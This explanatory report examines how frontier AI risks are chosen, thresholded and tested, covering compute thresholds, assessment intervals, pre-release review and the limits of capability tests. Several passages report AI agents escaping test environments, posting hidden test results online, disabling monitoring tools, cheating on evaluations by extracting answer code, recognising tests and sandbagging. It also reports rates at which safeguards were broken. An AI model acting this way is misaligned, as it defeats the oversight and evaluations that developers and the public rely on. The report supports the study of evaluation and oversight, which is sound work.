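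Maynard calls neglected but important risks "orphan risks". He compared documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and identified four filters that determine which risks companies include: whether they can measure the risks, how severe the risks are, whether anyone can audit the work, and how much managing the risks would disadvantage the company against its competitors. OpenAI explicitly lists measurability and severity among its criteria. The effect of competitive disadvantage is harder to prove, since no company is likely to write that it dropped a risk because testing for it would slow down a product.

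Commercial interests may also affect which risks companies talk about. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that AI companies emphasise competition with China partly because they see the government as a customer and regulator. Open models get less scrutiny, although they may cause many of the less extreme risks.

Maynard proposes treating risk as a threat to anything people value, which would include harms that deaths and dollars don't measure. Almost anything could qualify under such a broad definition, so a company would still need some way to decide which risks deserve tests and which can stop a release.

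### Whether speculative threats distract from known ones

Some terrorism researchers think speculative threats already get too much attention. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many predicted threats rest on worst-case speculation, and that terrorists usually prefer technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional attacks about as much importance as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

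AI companies haven't solved the problem of conventional attacks. On 18 November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings in American cities. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, have used Claude Code to write guidance software for a rocket.

Concentrating on the wrong threat can have terrible results. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, senior American officials were so preoccupied with states such as Iraq before the attacks of 11 September 2001 that they discounted al-Qaeda. Afterwards they feared that terrorists would get weapons of mass destruction from Iraq, which had none. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* puts the number of Iraqi civilians killed in the war and the fighting that followed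 at about 200,000. In the two decades after the invasion of Iraq, terrorists made only relatively crude weapons of mass destruction.

The same article nevertheless argues that the old fear may now be realistic, because AI and synthetic biology could let terrorists create pathogens in ways that earlier militants couldn't. It also argues that the warnings are more credible because they come from AI industry leaders rather than politicians, but this is a weak reason, since industry leaders also have interests to protect. The technical argument is stronger, although the laboratory trial with beginners suggests that the physical work was still a serious obstacle in 2025.

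A better reply to the sceptics is that past attacks are a poor guide to the worst possible ones. A threat with a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people has the same expected death toll as one that is certain to kill 1,000. The main question is how far to trust the 1%, which is usually a guess, whereas investigators can count the victims of past bombings.

Looking for threats also costs much less than guarding against them. Interviews with former fighters cost little compared with delaying a model, and they can reveal both ordinary harms and the beginnings of new ones. Companies mainly have to choose between known and speculative threats later, when they decide which tests to build and which safeguards to require, because that work is expensive.

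## Which models should be assessed, and how often?

Nobody can study millions of AI models closely. A practical system would screen every model quickly, examine the few that might be dangerous, and repeat both steps often enough that no model could cross a capability threshold unnoticed. Current laws are a rough version of this. They select models mainly by the computing power used in training, which works fairly well for chatbots but poorly for biological tools. They also allow up to a year between some reviews, and at recent rates of progress, the length of task that leading models can complete may grow about eightfold in that time.

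### A cheap screen for all models and close study of a few

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack cost about $400,000 in computing alone. Even at half that price, a close study of each of the 2.96 million public models on Hugging Face would cost about $590 billion. A $10 automated test of each would cost about $30 million.

A quick screening test will misclassify some models. Suppose 300 of 3 million models are dangerous, and the screen flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 285 dangerous models and about 30,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged models is dangerous. A second, more thorough test can clear the false alarms, but nobody will retest the 15 dangerous models that the screen missed, so it is better for a screen to flag too many models than too few.

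According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets legal requirements, some automated tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has. To decide whether it has, the company also uses expert testers and more expensive outside evaluations.

Many public models are slightly changed copies of others, so assessors can often test the original and then check only what changed. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, takes a similar approach. The section reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* excuses companies from some duties if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. This exemption is sensible for a compressed copy, but it would be a mistake for the roughly 15,000 models on Hugging Face that people have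 altered to remove their refusals, because those models may be as capable as the originals and much easier to misuse.

### Thresholds based on computing power

Most laws on leading models screen them more simply, by the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The table shows three thresholds. 10^25 means a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

| Rule | Threshold | Models it applies to |
|---|---|---|
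| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | general-purpose models, which the law then presumes to pose "systemic risk" |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | general-purpose models, which the law calls "frontier models" |
| US executive order of 2023, since revoked | 10^23 operations | models trained mainly on biological sequences |

Ten thousand chips that each do 10^15 operations a second without interruption would reach the biological threshold in less than three hours, the EU's in about 12 days and California's in just under four months.

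Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. A regulator can therefore identify a model before there is anything to test. Halstead points out that computing power also strongly predicts ability in chatbots.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds a second filter, based on revenue. Any developer above the computing threshold must publish basic information about its model. Those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged in the law that their models may pose a catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

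The EU's threshold may soon have the opposite problem and cover too many models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed its rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement that accompanies the text on the Future of Life Institute's site, they warn that a threshold of 10^25 operations may soon no longer distinguish the most advanced models, because estimates suggest hundreds of models will exceed it within a few years. They propose raising the threshold, letting companies contest their inclusion quickly, or taking a model's abilities into account.

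Raising the threshold would keep the list short. The experts' view follows from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which concerns abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under that definition, a model can drop out of the category because someone else trains a more capable one, even though it remains just as able to help an attacker. Dropping it is reasonable if defences have improved in the meantime, or if the attacker could download a better model anyway. The Code uses the second argument when it exempts companies from protecting a model against theft if a more capable open-weight model exists. If neither condition holds, raising the threshold could lead to the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum describes.

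### What a computing threshold misses

Biological tools vary much more than chatbots do, so computing power is a less reliable guide to which of them are dangerous. They are also relatively cheap to develop. Soon after the US order, Halstead found only three publicly known models above 10^23 operations, and thought the reporting rule might apply to just one existing tool. RAND later rated 13 tools Red. Some of these may be newer and larger than those Halstead knew about, but the comparison suggests the threshold would have missed most of the tools that worried specialists.

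A lower threshold wouldn't solve this, because it would catch more large but harmless tools and could still miss a small dangerous one. The EU's rules leave an even larger gap. According to Halstead, no biological tool exceeded 10^25 operations at the time, and the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models probably don't cover such tools anyway, because each does too narrow a range of tasks. The rules would cover a chatbot with advanced biological abilities built in.

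Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, causes a different problem. The small model can learn from good answers without repeating the training that produced them. Suppose the large model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the small one takes 10^24. The small model is at 1% of California's threshold and 10% of the EU's, although much of what it can do came from a model above both.

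Under California's law, developers must add up the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or other major changes, so they can't escape the law by splitting the training into stages. But a distilled model is usually a new model, not a modified version of the larger one. On a plain reading of the law, the computing power used to train the larger model therefore doesn't count towards the distilled model's total.

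Models below a company's best are already reaching high risk ratings, whether or not distillation is the reason. Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 needs the same CB-1 safeguards as its larger models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) links to a report that OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cyberattack, though only Astra reaches High for AI self-improvement. These ratings show that assessing only a company's best model would be a mistake, although they don't show that either OpenAI model is below a legal threshold.

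Computing thresholds also miss most gains that come after training. California counts the computing used for further training, but not new tools, better scaffolding or more time to reason about each answer. Most of the additions that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were worth a fivefold increase in training computation. With one of these, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could perform on some tests like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26. That is above California's threshold, but the model's legal total would still be 3 × 10^25.

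The EU's Code treats new tools and extra computing power during use as possible reasons to update a model's assessment. But this applies only to models already covered by the rules, either because they meet the 10^25 threshold or because a regulator decided to include them.

### Reviews of published research

Halstead proposes that governments choose which biological tools to assess by regularly reviewing the scientific literature. Reviewers would first list the dangerous abilities a tool might have and estimate how much risk each would create. They would then search published papers for evidence that existing tools have those abilities. Depending on what they found, a government could order closer tests, issue guidance or write new rules.

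The main advantage of a literature review is that it avoids creating new dangerous knowledge. A tester can usually check whether a chatbot gives away dangerous knowledge by comparing its answers with what experts already know. But to check whether a biological tool can design a worse virus, someone might have to design the virus and grow it. A list of the most worrying tools could still help an attacker, so Halstead recommends keeping the review's results private.

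The method depends on what developers publish, so it can miss an ability that nobody has tested or that a company keeps secret. It also examines tools after release, when developers can no longer withdraw an open-source one. Halstead accepts that governments might eventually need to approve especially risky tools before developers release them.

RAND's index of biological tools is close to what he had in mind. It also shows how much depends on the initial screening, since the team did not score most of the tools it found.

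Halstead doesn't say how often governments should repeat the reviews. A fixed schedule based only on new tools would probably be too slow, because an old tool can become more dangerous when general-purpose agents learn to operate it. A big improvement in agents is therefore a good reason to review the tools again, even if the tools haven't changed.

### How far ability can grow between assessments

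A parent who measures a child once a year can use the result to decide when to move the biscuit tin. If the child grows 7 centimetres a year, the parent has to move the tin while it is still more than 7 centimetres out of reach. If putting up a higher shelf takes three months, the parent needs to add almost 2 centimetres to that margin.

The same reasoning applies to AI models, except that their measured ability has been multiplying. If ability doubles at a steady rate, then between two assessments it grows by a factor of

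2^(interval / doubling time)

Kwa and colleagues found that leading models' time horizons on mostly software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's revised figures of January 2026 put the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024. Two months later, METR corrected its method and cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so 89 days is probably a little too short. In June 2026, Anthropic estimated roughly four months, and AISI's February estimate for cyber tasks was 4.7 months.

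| Time since the last assessment | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| 9 months | 2.4 times | 4.8 times | 8.4 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8.0 times | 17 times |

A developer also needs time to build safeguards once an assessment shows that they will be necessary. If it assesses its models every six months and needs three months to prepare, it has to look nine months ahead. With measured ability doubling every four months, it needs a safety margin of about 4.8 times, meaning it should start preparing as soon as a model's measured ability is within that factor of the threshold.

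Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours and a developer's best model reaches 8 hours on 1 January. The developer decides that safeguards can wait. By the next assessment, on 1 July, the horizon is about 23 hours, so the developer starts building them. They are ready on 1 October, when the horizon is about 38 hours, just below the threshold.

If the model had started with a 10-hour horizon, the same schedule would have failed, because the horizon would have reached 40 hours on 1 September, a month before the safeguards were ready.

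The formula can also be turned round to find the longest safe interval:

interval = doubling time × log2(margin) − preparation time

Here log2(margin) is the number of doublings that fit within the margin, so a margin of 4 times allows two. With that margin and three months needed to prepare safeguards, a developer could wait 11 months between assessments if ability doubled every seven months, five months if it doubled every four, and slightly less than three if it doubled every 89 days. With a margin of 2 times and an 89-day doubling time, no interval is short enough, because ability doubles before the safeguards are ready.

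A wrong estimate of the doubling time can therefore leave a developer with too small a margin. A developer that assumed ability doubled every seven months would think a margin of 2.4 times was enough for nine months. If ability doubled every 89 days instead, it would exceed that margin in less than four months, before the next six-monthly assessment started.

A developer can also pause instead of keeping such a large margin. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had temporarily slowed its scaling, and paused some training for two weeks, so that its safeguards could catch up. If a developer stops improving its models while it prepares, its margin has to cover only the six months between assessments, so 2.8 times is enough. But a pause doesn't stop rivals, or outsiders who build better scaffolding for models already on the market. It also does little to help hospitals and software companies that need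 time to prepare for models from every developer.

### The assumptions behind the arithmetic

The calculation's main assumption is that the threshold can be put on the same scale as the measured ability. The 40-hour threshold above is invented, and neither OpenAI's High level for cyberattack nor Anthropic's CB-1 translates into a number of hours. If a developer attempted the translation and set the threshold twice as high as it should be, it would lose four months of warning, assuming ability doubles every four months.

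The doubling times also come from computer-based tasks, and nobody has a comparable figure for help with physical laboratory work. Applying the four-month doubling time to biological weapons would give a precise answer based on very little evidence.

Assuming steady growth is also a simplification. Abilities increase when developers train new models, and a single model may bring a large jump, as GPT-6 Astra did on Zero Energy. A margin based on average growth might not have covered that jump. METR also considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the recent pace has continued.

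Risk doesn't necessarily double when the time horizon doubles, because it depends on whether the longer tasks include the attacker's bottleneck. The arithmetic is most useful for spotting an interval between assessments that is plainly too long, and it can't establish that an interval is safe.

### What the rules require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm notes that the New York legislature had approved a similar measure. That law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares California's rules with the EU's Code and with OpenAI's account of how it complies with both.

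| Rules | Events that lead to an assessment or report | Fixed intervals |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | release of a model, major changes to it, serious incidents | 6 months for reports on a company's most capable models, with exceptions; 12 months for its framework |
| California's SB 53 | release of a new or substantially modified model | 3 months for summaries about internal use, or another reasonable schedule; 12 months for the framework |
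| OpenAI's framework | an updated model, or reason to think the risk has changed | a decision every 6 months on whether to update a report; 12 months for the framework |

With a four-month doubling time, the yearly reviews would need an eightfold margin even if new safeguards took no time to build. OpenAI went from its first High rating for cyberattack to its first Critical one in less than seven months, so a company that updated its framework only once a year could have crossed both thresholds between two reviews.

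In practice, new releases prompt most assessments. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI had to assess a new model long before the six-month mark. The fixed intervals matter most for a model that stays on the market for a long time while people find new tools and uses for it.

The Code comes closest to the arithmetic above. It requires a safety margin that accounts for improvements after an assessment, and it asks companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached. These estimates can be ranges or probabilities, as long as the company explains its assumptions. The yearly review must also consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. But the Code sets no minimum margin, so a company can use a small one if it can justify the choice.

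Between major assessments, companies that sign the Code also run lighter tests at "trigger points", which they can define by measures such as time, training computation, stage of development or the number of people with access. A combination is probably best, because a test every three months could miss a very large training run that starts and finishes between tests, and a test at each doubling of training computation would miss a new set of tools given to the model.

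OpenAI's version of the six-month rule is slightly weaker than the Code's. The Code excuses a company from updating its report if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. OpenAI says it won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't "materially changed". It promises elsewhere to update a report if new uses materially increase the risk, so the difference may be small in practice, though OpenAI decides what counts as material.

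California leaves even more to the developer. The company's own framework explains when a model has changed enough to need a new public report. The law doesn't require developers to regularly reassess a released model they haven't modified, even if outsiders have found ways to make it much more capable. The three-monthly summaries cover "any assessment" of risk from internal use. That wording requires a company to report the results of its assessments, but doesn't clearly require a new one every three months.

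Company policies vary too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of the 12 companies with published policies specified when or how often they would evaluate their models. Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI did not. Companies usually promised tests during training and before and after release. Only seven of the 12 promised to try to bring out a model's full abilities in those tests, and frequent testing is of limited use if it consistently underestimates the model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revised their policies since METR's comparison, which dates from December 2025.

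An incident can be a better reason to reassess a model than a scheduled date. Under the Code, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model can be grounds for an update, even if another company made that model. Anthropic did something like this voluntarily when it searched its own test runs after the Hugging Face attack.

This depends on companies quickly learning about one another's incidents. The Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU's AI Office. California allows 15 days for a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But California's definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might qualify only if the agents had deceived their developer in a way that clearly increased the risk of catastrophe.

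### Assessment before release

Models can cause harm before their developers release them, so a test just before release may come too late. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed within days of each other in July 2026. One was the attack on Hugging Face. In the other, an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, found a way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

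OpenAI had tested the second model before letting staff use it, but its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests based on those failures. This is a reason to widen access gradually and to restrict what the model can reach during this early use, because the first few users may find problems that no test was designed to detect.

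OpenAI has since described a more formal process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. According to EconoTimes, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage:

- During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access in isolated computing environments. It tests the barriers by having teams of its own models try to escape. Monitors cover all activity by the most capable research models, and if one reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.
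- Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees can then use it with the internet and company systems.
- Before public release, OpenAI runs further safety tests and examines the alerts from internal use. Outside parties also test its most capable models and their protections against misuse.

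The first stage is the hardest to review because a model gains abilities while it is still in training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time, so a review before internal use would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI therefore has to rely more on containment and monitoring during research.

OpenAI says its new control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. That would be very useful once someone had decided to act, but in July OpenAI was slow to recognise the attack. Automatic pauses should help, provided that the monitors detect the attack.

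The process has already delayed some work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Within a week of the restart, two OpenAI agents disabled monitoring tools during ordinary coding work. Those failures had a different cause from the earlier incident, so fixing one gap in the research environment didn't make internal use safe.

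Developers also have a conflict of interest when they review their own models, because they lose money if a release is late. In November, OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will check whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's alignment tests.

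This is a big change from giving outsiders a finished model shortly before release. The assessors may see unfinished models, training data, source code and internal discussions, depending on what each assessment needs. But they work under agreements with OpenAI, and nobody has yet published results from this programme that show how much they can influence a decision. California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped testing environments, and asked the court to go further by ordering safeguards.

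### Public risk trackers

Most people can't see these internal reviews, so public trackers are a useful check, though they measure quite different things. AISI tests what leading models can do, most recently with Zero Energy, while RAND's observatory rates biological tools from published evidence.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, mostly measures how well safeguards hold and how agents behave. Gray Swan tests each new release on private benchmarks so that developers can't train models on the questions. By 2 December 2026 it had published reports on 78 models. The table shows three from November. The first two columns of results give the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards, and the last gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks.

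| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

These percentages are low for one attempt, but attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would give an attacker a 51% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards at least once, and a 95% chance of getting past Gemini 4 Neon's. The chances are probably lower for an attacker who repeats similar tricks, and a developer may ban the account long before the fiftieth attempt.

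Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. In its November competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. Only 1,179 participants had any success. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

How dangerous a model is depends on its ability as well as its safeguards. A very capable model whose safeguards fail 1% of the time could be more dangerous than a weak chatbot that answers every question about weapons, because the weak chatbot's answers may be useless. Someone choosing which models to study closely would therefore need both Gray Swan's results and a measure of ability. Ability matters even more for open-weight models, because an attacker can remove their safeguards altogether.

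Trackers can also fall behind. By December 2026, Shanghai AI Lab's ratings for biology and chemistry were 17 months old. Ability would increase nineteenfold in that time if it doubled every four months, though that doubling time may not apply to biology.

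## Can tests still show that a model is below a threshold?

Tests can still show that a weak model is below a threshold, or that a leading model is below one in areas where it keeps failing. They have become much less reliable for leading models' software and hacking abilities, because those models can do many of the testers' longest tasks, sometimes cheat, and may notice that they are being tested. Developers now often add safeguards because they can't rule out a danger, even though no test has demonstrated one.

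### What a failed test can rule out

Suppose a parent wants to know whether a four-year-old can reach the biscuit tin on a high shelf. The parent puts a biscuit on a lower shelf and asks the child to fetch it. If she tries hard and fails, she can't reach the tin yet either, but if she succeeds, the tin may still be out of reach. Her failure means little if she wasn't hungry, or if someone leaves a stool in the kitchen the next day.

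Developers can't run a real attack, so they usually test a model on something easier. The model's failure is good evidence of safety only if the test is easier than the attack and the testers got the model to perform as well as it can, a process called elicitation. If the model passes, that mostly means they need a harder test.

Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. The test is fairly easy, so a harmless model would pass it 40% of the time. The table shows how the result should change the developer's estimate.

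| How often a dangerous model would pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (good elicitation) | 2% | 37% |
| 50% (poor elicitation) | 17% | 24% |

With good elicitation, a failed test nearly settles the matter. With poor elicitation, it barely changes the estimate.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three ways to rule out a danger. The easiest is to show that a model is weaker than one the developer has already judged safe. If it isn't weaker, testers can check whether it removes a bottleneck that experts have identified. They can also simulate much of an attack, as the laboratory trial with beginners did, so that they don't have to guess the bottleneck correctly. A wrong guess could lead them to miss a danger, because a model that fails a test of inventing new biological threats might still help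 an attacker in another way.

### When a model outgrows the test

In late 2025, METR could still rule out some dangers by measuring a model's time horizon. It estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR judged the model to be a low-risk improvement on earlier ones, both for automated AI research and for AI systems copying themselves without permission.

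METR then raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but this soon wasn't enough. According to The Decoder, METR distrusts results above 16 hours because only five of the 228 tasks were meant to last at least that long.

Five tasks are too few to rule much out. A model that can do 45% of all such tasks still has about a 5% chance of failing all five. Running each task several times doesn't help much, because repeated runs of the same task tend to give the same result.

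Cheating also makes test results harder to interpret. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
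|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

11,400 hours is almost six years of work at 2,000 hours a year. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. If a developer had set a threshold at 40 hours, the model would have been below it under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two.

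METR's usual rule makes sense for testing whether a model can do honest software work. It is harder to defend for testing cyberattack ability, where much of the skill is finding an unintended way in. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

It still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. This argument is reasonable while existing models are well below the threshold, but it becomes weaker as they approach it, because even a small improvement might then be enough to cross it.

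*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In November 2026, METR replaced its time horizon chart with one based on a wider range of tasks. The new tasks include much longer ones and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

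Such failures can still help rule out a danger that depends on judgement, such as AI running a whole research programme by itself, but they are of little use for ruling out a cyberattack, which may not need that kind of judgement.

### Why a pass doesn't prove danger

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, but real work often depends on other people, background knowledge and goals that nobody has fully written down. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the whole result instead of using an automatic score. METR also expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work, so a 16-hour horizon for software doesn't imply a 16-hour horizon in a laboratory.

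Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google already show that the tasks models can handle are much shorter in real work than in METR's tests.

This is a good reason not to treat a long horizon as proof of danger, but it is only partly reassuring, because office work may also be a poor guide to attacks. An employee usually has to finish a particular job and produce something that colleagues can maintain, whereas a criminal can choose the easiest of many targets and needs the code to work only once.

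### Tools that arrive after the test

The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. Otherwise, a low score may only reflect refusals, which an attacker may be able to get around. Testers should also give the model the tools and help that a realistic attacker would have. A state agency could have far more of both than a beginner, so the same model may need several tests for different actors.

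Testers can't use tools that don't exist yet. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for later improvements, or treating a result as valid only for a limited time. A time limit doesn't work for an open-weight model, so the margin has to cover every tool people might build for as long as the model is in use.

### Models that recognise tests or hold back

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In one experimental OpenAI training run, a model's rate of evaluation awareness (showing signs of recognising that it was in a test) rose from 2% to 20.6%.

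That is about a tenfold increase, but its effect on test results could be small. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test, and never cheats when it does. It will cheat in about 8% of tests if it recognises 20.6% of them, but in only 1% if it recognises 90%, which would make it look ten times safer than it is. The error could also be large even if the overall recognition rate is low, provided the tests the model recognises are mostly the ones that matter most, such as those about weapons.

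Models can also be wrong about whether they are in a test. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems after it concluded that the internet it could see was simulated. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will behave better when it suspects a test.

Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, more directly undermines efforts to show that a model is below a threshold, because a model that hides an ability gets the same low score as one that lacks it. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI system to read the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about whether the results could be misleading.

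This method works only while a model's written reasoning is a reasonably accurate account of what it is doing. If developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to stop writing them down. METR therefore approved of OpenAI's decision not to train Sol with such penalties. It also found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because if OpenAI could catch cheating, it would probably also catch something worse.

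For the same reason, a test that finds no problem is harder to interpret. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave better. METR thinks an ordinary test before release can't tell which has happened, and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out.

### "Cannot rule out" as a decision

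When tests can't show whether a model is dangerous, its developer still has to decide how to handle it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It had only a few days of test results and was still testing the model, but it restricted Astra's access to networks and tools and set up monitors to read the model's reasoning whenever it acted as an agent. Anthropic's biology safeguards are based on a similar decision.

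Such a decision weighs the cost of a delay against the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose a developer can release a model now and add safeguards in three months, or delay the release until they are ready. Waiting is worthwhile if

p × q × L > C

Here p is the chance that the model is dangerous, q is the chance that a dangerous model without safeguards leads to a catastrophe in those three months, L is the loss from the catastrophe, and C is the loss from the delay, including the good that people would have done with the model.

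With invented values of 10% for p, 1% for q, $100 billion for L and $60 million for C, the expected loss from an early release is $100 million, so waiting is better by $40 million. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Net benefit of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance that the model is dangerous | 5% to 20% | −$10 million to +$140 million |
| q, chance that a dangerous model leads to catastrophe | 0.1% to 5% | −$50 million to +$440 million |
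| L, loss from the catastrophe | $50 billion to $200 billion | −$10 million to +$140 million |
| C, cost of delay | $30 million to $120 million | +$70 million to −$20 million |

Doubling p, q or L would have the same effect, because the formula multiplies them. In this example, q contributes the most uncertainty to the answer. This is a problem for developers because tests of ability mostly help them estimate p, while q depends on how many people want to cause a catastrophe, what else they need and how well defenders respond.

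The example assumes that waiting removes the whole risk for three months. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, waiting removes much less of it.

More testing is easier to justify than a delay because it is much cheaper. But if even close study can't rule out danger, every new model will get the same label, which will then no longer help developers decide which models need the most protection.

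### Estimating the risk itself

One proposed solution is to use risk models, which estimate the probability of harm from the AI model's ability, the people who might use it and the defences they would face. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues criticised cyber thresholds that treat a model as risky above a certain level of ability and safe below it. They also objected to vague terms such as "meaningful" uplift. A few companies have been more precise. The AI company Magic, for example, specifies a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days.

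Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each box represents an uncertain fact, such as how good a model is at writing exploits, and arrows show which facts affect others. Analysts give each box a set of probabilities, then use a standard calculation to update the probabilities throughout the network when new evidence arrives.

In this invented example, there is a 50% chance that a capable group attempts a certain attack this year. The table gives the chance that an attempt succeeds.

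| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| Model below expert level | 10% | 2% |
| Model at expert level | 40% | 8% |

If there is a 30% chance that the model is at expert level and a 60% chance that defences are strong, the chance of a successful attack this year is 4.9%. If a new test raises the estimated chance of expert-level ability to 90%, the risk rises to 9.6%. If defenders then raise the chance of strong defences to 90%, it falls to 5.2%. With a threshold of 8%, the model would cross it and later drop back below it without changing.

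A real network would need many more boxes, and probably an arrow from the model's ability to the number of attempts. Jackson and colleagues admit that the data for such a network are often missing and that experts disagree. Some of the available data are also biased, because security companies may exaggerate threats to sell their products. Someone has to update the network as attackers and defenders change. Even if the 5.2% estimate were perfect, a government would still have to decide whether 5.2% is acceptable.

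The September 2026 paper on their expert workshop also describes how quickly the number of possible links between inputs grows: 5 inputs form 10 pairs, but 10 inputs form 45. Most risk models avoid accounting for these links by assuming that the inputs are independent, which they rarely are.

These estimates are even harder to check. Engineers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but no AI catastrophe has occurred that could test an AI risk model. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a risk model separately and seeing how much the result changes when the inputs do, though one that passes these checks can still be wrong.

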